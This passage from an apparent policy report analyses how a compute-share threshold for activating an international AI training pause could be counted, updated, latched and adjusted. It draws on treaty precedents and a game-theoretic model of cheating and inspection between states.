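| Recount only when a state signs | The pause begins on 31 July 2028 and continues at least until another state signs |
| Any schedule, with a latch | The pause begins on 31 July 2028, and later figures cannot end it |
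| Continuous or annual updates, with a twelve-month holding period | The pause never begins |

A pause of seven weeks would be worse than none, since the signatories would have interrupted their training and given their rivals time to catch up. Outsiders could also end such a pause on purpose. On the day of the last signature, they would need to add only about 3 percent to their own capacity to bring the coalition's share back down to 75 percent. The pause also makes a drop in that share more likely, because companies barred from training frontier models will probably buy fewer chips.

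A latch prevents this by treating the condition as permanently met once the signatories have met it. Treaties usually work this way. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. That rule refers to the number of parties, not their shares, so a compute-weighted pledge should contain its own latch.

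A holding period requires the coalition to stay above the threshold for a set time before the pause begins. It protects against brief peaks and estimation errors. In the example with quarterly estimates, requiring two consecutive results above 75 percent would cut the chance of a false start within a year from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

The main drawback of a holding period is that it gives everyone advance warning of the pause. If signatories can leave on four months' notice, a twelve-month holding period gives them time to withdraw before the pause binds them. Outsiders can also use the time to buy chips. In most cases a latch based on one carefully checked count would be better. If negotiators still want a holding period, it should be shorter than the notice period.

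A latch can keep a coalition in a pause that covers a shrinking share of the world's compute. The terms for ending the pause have to address this, because the activation condition has no further effect once the pause begins.

### The Ballast Water Convention's recount

Ships carry water in their tanks for stability, and releasing it in a distant port can spread invasive species. The Ballast Water Management Convention addresses this problem. It was to take effect twelve months after ratification by 30 states together holding 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used current fleet figures to decide when states had met that condition.

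By the end of November 2015, 47 states had ratified the Ballast Water Convention. The last three were Indonesia (1.1 percent of world tonnage), Morocco (0.03 percent) and Ghana (0.01 percent), according to 2014 figures in The Maritime Executive's *Just How Close is the Ballast Water Convention?* (2015). New figures released in December suggested that the ratifying states' combined share might be just over 35 percent. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015) that the margin was as low as 0.02 to 0.03 percent, about Morocco's share.

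IMO (2015) explained that a private company, IHS Maritime & Trade, normally supplies fleet data twice a year. The 31 December data are used for treaties, and the 30 June data are used to work out each member's financial contribution. The figures released in December were the 30 June data and included unverified numbers. Some parties had also gained tonnage since June, while others had lost it. The head of the IMO therefore ordered a recount as of the dates on which the three states had ratified.

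In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the ratifying states' share of world tonnage at 34.56 percent at most. The final figure was 34.35 percent, according to Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016). The correction was more than twenty times as large as the margin by which the threshold had appeared to be met. Shipowners waited about two months, until the January announcement, to learn that the rules would not apply from 24 November 2016.

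Finland joined on 8 September 2016. The convention then had five more members than in November and passed the 35 percent threshold, with 35.1441 percent of world tonnage (IMO, 2016). Finland has only 0.14 percent, according to Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016). The other members had almost exactly 35 percent, so the rounded figures do not show whether they would have passed the threshold without Finland. The Finnish government did not know either. Its transport ministry said that the IMO's September count would determine when the convention took effect, PortNews reported.

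In its recount, the IMO sensibly chose the ratification dates as the reference point and announced nothing until it had checked the data. If the first figures had been right, the twelve months would have run from the November ratifications, so the recount would not have delayed the convention. The sample activation clause allows only thirty days between the last signature and the pause, much less than the IMO needed, so training might have to stop before anyone knew whether the condition had been met.

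A chip count would also be less accurate than a ship count. Ships are listed in public registers, but estimates of China's compute share range from 5 to 15 percent. Errors may also make activation easier, because signatories are more likely than outsiders to open their data centres to inspectors. If a coalition really holds 73 percent but inspectors miss a tenth of the capacity outside it, the official figure will be 75 percent.

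### The Hong Kong Convention, where a new member can raise the bar

The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which governments adopted in 2009, added a test based on the members' own fleets. IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention* says that to enter into force, the convention needed at least 15 states, at least 40 percent of world tonnage, and enough recycling capacity to handle 3 percent of the members' combined tonnage.

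As more fleets join, the members need more recycling capacity. If they have 30 percent of world tonnage, they must be able to recycle 0.9 percent of world tonnage a year, so a capacity of 1 percent would pass the capacity test. If a state with 15 percent of world tonnage and no recycling yards then joined, the members would meet the tonnage test but fail the capacity test, because they would now need 1.35 percent.

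The Hong Kong ship recycling convention met its conditions for entry into force in June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined together. Bangladesh supplied the missing recycling capacity and Liberia the missing tonnage, according to Seatrade Maritime News (2023). Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention* (2023) put the total at 22 states with about 45.81 percent of world tonnage, so they needed recycling capacity of about 1.37 percent.

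The convention took effect two years later, on 26 June 2025. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* lists 24 parties with 57.15 percent of world tonnage. For a group that size, the old test would require recycling capacity equal to 1.71 percent of world tonnage, but the members only had to pass it once.

Negotiators of a pause might want a similar test for inspections, such as having enough trained inspectors to check 5 percent of the signatories' chips each month. If every other country had already signed, an American signature would multiply the number of inspectors needed by about 3.6, so the state whose participation matters most could delay the pause by joining. Negotiators can avoid this by setting a fixed number of inspectors, or by giving each new signatory some months to train its share of the inspectors before its chips count in the test.

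### The National Popular Vote compact and the census

Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, some US states have agreed to give their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate wins the most votes nationwide. The compact applies only when its members hold a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538. Each state has one electoral vote per seat in Congress. House seats are redistributed after each ten-year census, so how much each state counts toward the fixed threshold can change on a schedule.

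The compact's members, 18 states and the District of Columbia, have 222 electoral votes and need another 48, according to National Popular Vote (2026), the campaign group behind the compact. Virginia joined in April 2026, twenty years after the campaign began. OPB's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026) predicts legal challenges if the compact ever reaches 270. In November, Democrats won full control of the state governments of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which together have 61 votes.

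The National Popular Vote compact can lose electoral votes after a census even if no member leaves. In 2019, its members were 15 states and the District of Columbia, with 196 electoral votes in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*. After the 2020 census, the same members had 195, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Agreement among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (2022).

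The compact could lose much more after the next census. Quinterno (2026), in *Could NC Add a US House Seat in 2030?*, projected each state's House seats assuming that the population trends of 2020 to 2025 continue. California would lose four seats, New York two, and Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon and Rhode Island one each. All six states are members, so the compact's total would fall from 222 to 212.

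This could cause the same problem as in the worked case above. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona and Nevada join in 2027, the compact will have 273 votes and apply to the 2028 election. On Quinterno's projection, the same members would have only 263 votes in 2032, and the compact would no longer apply. If Wisconsin joined too, the members would start with 283 votes and still have 272 in 2032.

With such a small margin, a single seat matters. The Brennan Center's *How States' Seats in the U.S. House Could Change* (2026) projects that Illinois will keep all its seats, and finds that if immigration fell to zero, Wisconsin would keep the seat it is otherwise expected to lose.

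The compact deals with changing totals by testing them on a set date in each election year. Under the text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, it governs an election if its members hold a majority on 20 July of that year. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next president or vice president has qualified for office, so the result of the test holds for that election.

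A pause could use the same kind of temporary latch. If the signatories met the threshold on a fixed date, the pause would last two years whatever happened to their shares, and then they would be tested again. This would prevent a pause of seven weeks without binding a shrinking coalition forever. It would be riskier for compute than for electoral votes, because an outsider could spend the two years buying chips to make the coalition fail its next test, while nobody can move millions of people into a state before a census.

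States can still legally influence their census results. The Brennan Center reports that California spent $187 million encouraging people to take part in the 2020 census, and New York State and New York City together spent $100 million. Texas spent no state money. Texas, Florida and Arizona then gained fewer seats than expected because of undercounts, while New York and Minnesota kept seats that forecasters had expected them to lose. In a compute count, a government that helps inspectors find every chip will likewise get a larger share than one that does the minimum.

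### IMF quotas and the power to block an update

Members of the International Monetary Fund have quotas that largely determine how many votes they have, how much they contribute and how much they can borrow. The Fund reviews the quotas at least every five years, but any change needs 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block a change alone.

According to Sputnik's *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026), a Russian state media report, China and India have the strongest interest in new IMF quotas, and the United States opposes the reviews because it could lose its veto. Moscow has its own reasons to present the dispute this way, but the motive is plausible, since the United States could no longer block a decision with a share below 15 percent. Changes have been slow. A package agreed in 2010 moved votes towards emerging economies but took effect only in January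 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The review that ended in 2023 raised every quota by half, which left the shares unchanged.

A state may have similar reasons to block new compute shares. If the threshold is 92 percent, a state with 10 percent of world compute has a veto, but a state with 5 percent does not. China would therefore gain by keeping the old figures if its share fell from 10 to 5 percent. Russia benefited in this way from Kyoto's fixed 1990 shares. If new shares needed approval from signatories with 85 percent of world compute, the United States could also block any update it disliked.

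New compute shares should therefore take effect automatically. Signatories could have a month to point out errors, and an independent body would decide whether to correct them. Only changes to the formula should require a vote.

### Why early restraint moves the pause further away

If the states that most want a pause build fewer data centres while they wait for others to sign, scheduled updates will reduce their compute share and make the threshold harder to reach.

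For example, signatories with 70 percent of world compute need another 5 points to reach 75 percent. If everyone's capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, they stay at 70 percent. But if the signatories slow down and only double their capacity each year, their share falls on every measure:

| Measure | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stock | 70% | 64.2% | 58.0% |
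| Share of the year's purchases | 70% | 59.3% | 52.9% |
| Three-year average of stock shares | 70% | 68.1% | 64.1% |

At the start, a state with 5 percent of compute could have completed the coalition. After one year it has 6 percent, but its signature would bring the coalition's total to only 70.2 percent. Counting purchases makes the penalty worse, and averaging only delays part of it.

If the signatories' computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, their share would pass 75 percent after about fifteen months without any new state joining. A pledge to pause AI training would then give its members a reason to buy chips faster than their rivals.

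A signatory could keep its compute share, and so avoid the penalty, by continuing to build data centres but using them for something other than frontier training. Rivals would find this restraint harder to believe than a halt in construction, because satellite images can show a new data centre but not what its chips are doing. The extra chips would also let the state start a large training run the day the pledge lapsed. The penalty therefore falls mainly on halting construction, the kind of restraint that would most reassure rivals.

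Updating shares on a schedule can also discourage states from signing early. In the model of signing now or waiting, a state far from the threshold narrowly preferred to sign because its signature raised the coalition's chance of coming within reach from 30 to 35 percent. If the state also planned to slow its construction, its share would shrink, and signing might raise the chance only to 32 percent. Signing would then be worth 2.36 points and waiting 2.4, so the state would wait and keep building.

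### Crediting a signatory with its share on the day it signed

The simplest remedy is to count each signatory at the compute share it had when it signed, so that slowing down no longer reduces its contribution. But these shares come from different dates and can add up to more than 100 percent.

If the United States signs with 72 percent of world compute and then doubles its capacity each year while everyone else's grows by a factor of 2.6, its share falls to 60.3 percent after two years and the other states hold the remaining 39.7 percent. If they all sign at that point, the shares in the formula add up to 111.7 percent, because the formula still uses the United States' original 72 percent.

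Double counting can start a pause too early. With a threshold of 85 percent, partners holding 13 percent would be enough to complete the American coalition. The signatories would then actually hold only 73.3 percent of world compute, leaving outsiders with 26.7 percent instead of the 15 percent the threshold was supposed to allow.

A better version credits the signatory with the extra capacity it would have had if it had grown as fast as the non-signatories, and adds that extra capacity to the world total. If the world starts with 100 units of compute, the United States has 288 units after two years and gets credit for another 199, which raises the world total from 477 units to 676. The United States again counts as 72 percent, but every other state's share becomes smaller, so the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent.

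| Rule | United States counts as | Real share its partners need for 85% | Real share left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current shares | 60.3% | 24.7% | 15.0% |
| Share at signing | 72% | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| Share at signing, with the credit added to the world total | 72% | 18.4% | 21.3% |

The adjusted credit removes the double counting, but the pause still leaves out more compute than it would under current shares. This is unavoidable if the agreement is to avoid penalizing restraint, because restraint has left the signatories with fewer chips. A drafter can limit the effect by ending the credit after a year or two. By then, new chips will make up most of the stock, so an old share will be a poor measure of what a pause would cover.

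Both forms of credit encourage a state to sign early if it expects its share to fall. If China expects its share to keep falling, for example, signing now would preserve its weight for as long as the credit lasted. But a plain signing-date share encourages a state to wait if its share is rising and it wants its signature to count for more. The United States, whose share is probably still growing, could add weight this way. The adjusted credit avoids this because a signatory that has kept up with non-signatories gets no credit and counts at its current share.

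Neither rule distinguishes restraint from ordinary slow growth. A signatory would receive the same credit if it had run short of electricity or if American export controls had cut off its supply of chips. Some governments may welcome this, since Washington could no longer reduce a signatory's weight through export policy. The alternative, crediting only data centres that a state had planned and then cancelled, would be worse. Governments could announce enormous projects they never intended to build, and inspectors could not check whether those projects would have gone ahead.

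### A sample updating clause

This clause could replace the reference to the frozen Annex in the sample activation clause. The figures are placeholders, and the Secretariat is an independent body that the signatories would have to set up.

> On 30 April each year, the Secretariat shall publish each state's installed AI computing capacity as of the previous 31 December. The new shares take effect on publication, without a vote. If a signatory's capacity has grown more slowly since signature than that of the non-signatories, the Secretariat shall add the shortfall to both that signatory's capacity and the world total, for up to two years after signature. If a signature or an annual update brings the signatories' combined share to within two points of the threshold or above it, the Secretariat shall recount capacity as of that day and publish the result within 90 days. If the recount shows that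 the signatories have reached the threshold, the activation condition remains met even if their share later falls.

The thirty days before the pause should run from the publication of the recount, so that nobody has to stop training based on provisional figures. But the recount establishes whether the signatories met the condition on the date of the decisive signature. If that signature came on 31 December 2029, the last day of the pledge, and the Secretariat confirmed in March 2030 that the condition had been met, the pledge would not have lapsed. The text should state this explicitly, because governments that regretted signing would have three months to argue that it had lapsed.

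## Raising or lowering the threshold over time

Updated compute shares show only the proportion of the world's chips that a pause would cover. Even if that proportion stays the same, the number of chips left out grows every year, and a drafter can raise the threshold to make up for this. There is also a case for lowering the threshold, since a pledge that is easier to activate is less likely to expire unused.

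### The share needed to hold outside compute constant

Let *K* be the world's total compute and *R* the amount of outside compute that the signatories are willing to tolerate. The signatories must then hold the remaining *K* − *R*, so

> required share = 1 − *R*/*K*

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute at signing and the signatories would tolerate 10 units outside the pause. The required share is then 90 percent. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which is close to recent rates, the same 10 units are 4 percent of the total a year later.

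| Years after signing | World compute | Required share with 10 units tolerated | Outside compute if the threshold stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 250 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 625 | 98.4% | 62.5 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 99.4% | 156 |

If the threshold stays at 90 percent, a pause that begins in the third year could leave more compute uncovered than the whole world had when the first states signed.

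The main reason for counting this way comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their proportion of the total. The paper makes this point about old chips, which some people think are not worth tracking down because new ones will soon outnumber them, but it applies equally to chips in countries that have not signed.

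Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. If the signatories reduced *R* at the same rate, the required share would be 98.7 percent after one year and 99.8 percent after two.

The training limit is little help in choosing *R*. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 800 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so preventing outsiders from exceeding that limit would require the agreement to cover almost every chip in the world. Even with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, *R* would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world stock at the end of 2025. Negotiators will have to decide how much outside progress they can accept and pick a figure.

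### How high the threshold can go

The required share is also the share a coalition would reach if outsiders stopped adding chips. In the example, a coalition that starts with 90 units would have 240 of the world's 250 after a year, which is 96 percent. A coalition could therefore keep up with a rising threshold by cutting off everyone else's chip supply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft superintelligence agreement, thinks a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could do this, because so few companies make the essential parts. But governments that have made only a conditional promise may not want to start a trade conflict over it.

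Without such controls, the coalition needs new members every year. Based on 2026 shares, the United States, China and three-quarters of the rest of the world hold 95.5 percent of world compute, just short of the 96 percent required after one year. By the second year, any group of states with more than 1.6 percent of world compute could block the pause.

Data on chip ownership are also too incomplete for such high thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. If outsiders owned all of these and the official count missed them, a coalition with an official share of 96 percent would have an actual share of about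 91 percent.

A threshold that rises without limit eventually has the same effect as an expiry date, except that nobody is formally released from the pledge. A ceiling of perhaps 95 percent would prevent that. Once the threshold reached the ceiling, outside compute could grow again, though only to half of what a constant 90 percent threshold would allow.

### Gan's agreement clock

Growing compute can also weaken a pause that has already begun. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop advancing their AI when one is six months ahead. Each can cheat by continuing in secret, and the paper examines how long inspections that both are willing to accept can deter this.

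#### How long the follower needs to catch up

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In a simple version, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a proportion *δ* of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops. The follower then catches up after

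> ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months

If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, the leader can stop for twice as long as its original head start before the follower catches up, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. In the full model, research speeds up over time, but Gan chose the settings to give the same 12 months.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore does research faster from the start.

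| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Detection rate needed to deter it, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

#### When monitoring becomes too expensive

The last column comes from a second calculation. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month, and the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance that they detect it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody notices in time, and 1 if the others find out and the race resumes. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

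> *e*^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

This means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, so *m* only has to be 0.032. Inspectors would then take 31 months on average to detect cheating, and would detect it in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough to deter a country in this example, which has little to gain from cheating and more to lose. It is less comforting for the other side, because if a country cheated anyway, it would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

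Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27*m* points at a detection rate of *m*. A joint pause is worth only 1.5 points more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a detection rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives 6.89 months, the shortest response time at which acceptable monitoring can still deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time drops to that level in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections strict enough to deter cheating would take away more points than the pause adds, and both countries would rather race.

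| Change to the example | When an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the price | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the price | Never |
| Leader needs one month to restart after detection | Until month 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| Both also do the same amount of safety research | Until month 25.5 |
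| Countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | Until month 12.4 |
| Racing is as dangerous as in Gan's full risk model | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks when the model stops applying, because from then on Gan's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Monitoring at half the price would still be affordable at that point.

The last row has an opening date as well as a closing date. In Gan's full risk model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and inspections don't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. If racing at full speed carries only a 25 percent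 chance of catastrophe to begin with, a pause is worth less to both countries, and the agreement holds only until month 0.1.

#### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself. If only the final result of the race mattered, cheating would not help the follower, because the leader would still be the first to reach the most advanced AI in the model.

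Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means growing fourfold each year, but the world stock grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that slower rate, Gan's formula for equal countries puts the closing date at about month 17 instead of month 12.4. If chips accumulate while the AI frontier stands still, a cheater needs less and less time to pass it, and this general result depends much less on such figures.

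### What the clock means before a pause begins

Gan's clock starts when a pause begins, so applying it to the activation condition is an inference. In the model, the threat is a cheating member of the agreement, whereas the threshold measures compute in countries that never joined and can train openly. Both countries are also still advancing before activation, and the gap between them may widen or narrow.

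The arithmetic of growing research capacity still applies. Suppose outsiders starting today would need 12 months for a certain advance, allowing for the expected growth in their compute. If their research capacity doubles every year, they would need only 7.0 months if they started a year later, and 3.9 months if they started after two years. Signatories that want to keep the same time to react therefore have to limit outside compute in absolute terms, as the required-share formula does.

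However, a higher threshold does nothing to stop signatories from cheating. A cheater would use its own chips, and a coalition with 98 percent of world compute also has 98 percent of the chips that could be used to break the pause. If a pledge waits two years to take effect, its members may have six times as many chips by then, and inspectors may have to work much faster than the drafters expected. Limiting the signatories' own chip stocks would help, as would better monitoring equipment.

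The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. An AI agreement could similarly set a minimum response time and adjust its limits to preserve that time. But nobody can yet measure response time for AI as reliably as inspectors can weigh uranium.

### The case for lowering the threshold

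A falling threshold makes a pause more likely to begin. Suppose a pledge activates at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year with a threshold of 92 percent, 20 percent with a threshold of 88 percent and 30 percent with a threshold of 84 percent. If the threshold stays at 92 percent, the chance of activation within three years is 26 percent. If it falls to 88 percent in the second year and 84 percent in the third, the chance is 45 percent.

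Lowering the threshold over time also takes away vetoes. With 10 percent of world compute, China could block a pause in the first year of this schedule. In the second year, the other countries could reach the 88 percent threshold without it, so China would have much less reason to hold out for concessions. Early signatories can point to the next reduction when a holdout asks for too much.

Lowering the threshold over time weakens the pause's coverage. In the first year, a threshold of 92 percent could leave out 8 of the world's 100 units of compute. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the third year's threshold of 84 percent would allow 100 of 625 units outside. That is 12.5 times the amount allowed in the first year, and as much compute as the entire world had when the agreement was signed.

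The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that early members of a small coalition also have more outside countries to watch and fewer partners to share the work, which will put off small states in particular. AI researchers may move to countries that have not joined, and companies there can undercut competitors bound by the rules. Members may also cheat more easily if they can send forbidden research abroad.

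The group still thinks an agreement can work without every country joining. It would give members access to shared computing clusters, and impose import bans and other restrictions on AI services from non-members. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It could enter into force once at least 11 countries or regional organisations, with two-thirds of the estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. Members later had to stop importing them from countries outside the treaty, and almost every country eventually joined.

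A modest threshold was less dangerous for the ozone treaty than it would be for an AI pause, because a country that kept making refrigerants did not gain military power over the countries that stopped. A lower threshold for a pause is much easier to defend if the largest AI powers and the countries that control the chip supply have already signed.

Any reduction also needs a floor above the likely American share of world compute, or the United States could end up pausing by itself.

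### Who should change the number

#### Fixed schedules and formulas

The simplest method is to write every future threshold into the text. Each government then knows what it has accepted, and nobody can lobby for a different number later. But the drafters must forecast compute growth. A schedule of 90, 96 and 98.4 percent keeps outside compute at 10 units if growth is 2.5-fold a year. The last step allows only 3.6 units if growth slows to 1.5-fold, and 17 if it speeds up to 3.3-fold.

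A formula adjusts the threshold automatically as the world total changes, but it has to use an estimate of that total, and an error in the estimate moves the threshold. If *R* is 10 units and inspectors estimate the world total at 120 units when it is actually 100, the required share becomes 91.7 percent instead of 90 percent. A drafter can avoid this by stating the condition directly as a maximum amount of outside compute. Whether the condition is met then depends on counting chips in countries that have not agreed to inspections, which is the hardest part of the count under any method.

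#### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Expert bodies can account for changes that a formula misses, such as a discovery that makes training much cheaper. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets governments act on such advice without negotiating a new treaty each time. The parties review its controls at least every four years, after expert panels report. They can then adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must receive a proposal six months before they vote on it, and try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as it has a majority among both developing and developed countries. The change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, and binds countries that voted against it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, adjustments apply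 automatically to every country that has ratified the protocol.

The 1990 meeting in London shows how much time this saves. The parties adjusted the limits on chemicals already in the treaty and adopted an amendment that added new chemicals. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed separate ratifications and did not enter into force until 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

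The parties used the procedure to go much further than they had first agreed. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, the original target for developed countries was to halve their consumption of CFCs, a group of refrigerants and propellants, by 1998. The parties later agreed to end that consumption almost entirely by 1996.

The original treaty also made the stricter option the default. In the 1987 wording, printed in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the 50 percent cut applied unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to stop the cut therefore needed a large majority. A pause pledge could likewise raise its threshold every year unless most signatories object.

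The voting rule for adjustments caused some difficulty. At first, an adjustment needed the support of countries with at least half of total consumption. The London Amendment replaced this with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, as UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) shows. Requiring the support of countries with at least half of the world's compute would give the United States a veto, because all other countries together hold less than half of the world's chips. Separate majorities of large and small AI powers would also be hard to arrange. If only the United States and China counted as large, both would have to agree to any change.

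Even this procedure is slow for AI. At least a year passes between proposing an adjustment and putting it into effect, and world compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the four years between required reviews, it would grow about 39-fold. A panel that advises on a pause threshold should report every year and leave the yearly arithmetic to a formula.

#### Compute thresholds in EU and Californian law

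Two existing laws set training compute thresholds that lawmakers expected to go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The law lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

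California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass them, so quick changes are less likely than in the EU.

Both laws mainly require companies to assess and report risks. Legislators may be willing to let officials revise a threshold when the result is more paperwork, but much less willing when the change could trigger a national halt in training.

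Experts disagree about how useful such figures are. In a 2025 survey of 166 experts by Schuett, Choi and colleagues, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, most agreed that AI thresholds should be future-proof and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Some liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure, while others warned that companies can game them and that they can quickly become ineffective. The survey covered limits for AI systems, not conditions for starting a treaty, but a share of world compute has the same strengths and weaknesses.

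#### Adjustable training limits in draft agreements

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed rules for changing a training limit. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The head of the agreement's technical body can change these limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the council's first members, and each has a veto.

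This is faster than the Montreal procedure but has the opposite default, since either government can restore the old limit by refusing its approval. In the main version of the draft, a single council member can block exceptions for activities such as medical technology. Another version, on the website of the superintelligence book If Anyone Builds It, requires a two-thirds vote of the council for these exceptions.

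Koopmanschap and Barten compared the training limits in several proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table adds how long 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak speed would need to reach each ban threshold.

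| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 2.9 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |

The strictest ban sets its threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, so a coalition that adopts it can tolerate less outside compute. A site of this size would take years to exceed a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only days to exceed one of 10²⁴.

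Koopmanschap and Barten explain that training limits have to fall as algorithms improve, and that violations then become harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is usually visible in satellite images because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. If owners try to hide their sites, inspectors cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 exists. Lowering the training limit therefore makes small amounts of outside compute matter more, and these are harder to count.

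A government also needs to know what it is promising to give up. If an expert body can lower the training limit while the pledge is pending, the text should specify how far, because a state that accepted a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might have refused one of 10²³.

### How each direction changes a state's reason to sign

In the earlier model of signing now or waiting, a pivotal state got 10 points for signing at once and 13 for holding out for a concession, so it waited.

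A rising threshold makes waiting riskier for this state, because next year its signature may no longer be enough to meet the threshold. If there is a 40 percent chance that no other state will supply the missing compute, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 13, or 7.8 points, and the state signs. The threat of a higher threshold works only if the coalition is almost complete. If the threshold rises before this state signs, the coalition needs another partner, which can then demand its own concession.

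A rising threshold discourages a state from signing early if it is still far from completing a coalition. In the model, the chance of a pause was 35 percent with an early signature and 30 percent without. If the rising threshold halves both chances, signing and waiting are each worth 1.2 points. If it cuts them by more than half, the state waits.

The effect of a falling threshold depends on what the pivotal state would do outside the pause. Suppose the threshold will fall far enough for the other states to start the pause without it next year. If it has no frontier AI companies, it would lose its chance of a concession by waiting. It would still benefit from the last four years of the pause, which is worth 8 points, but signing now would start the pause a year earlier and be worth 10. If it has strong AI companies, it could keep training while its rivals stop. That would be worth 3 points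 a year more than a race, or 12 points over four years, so it would still rather wait.

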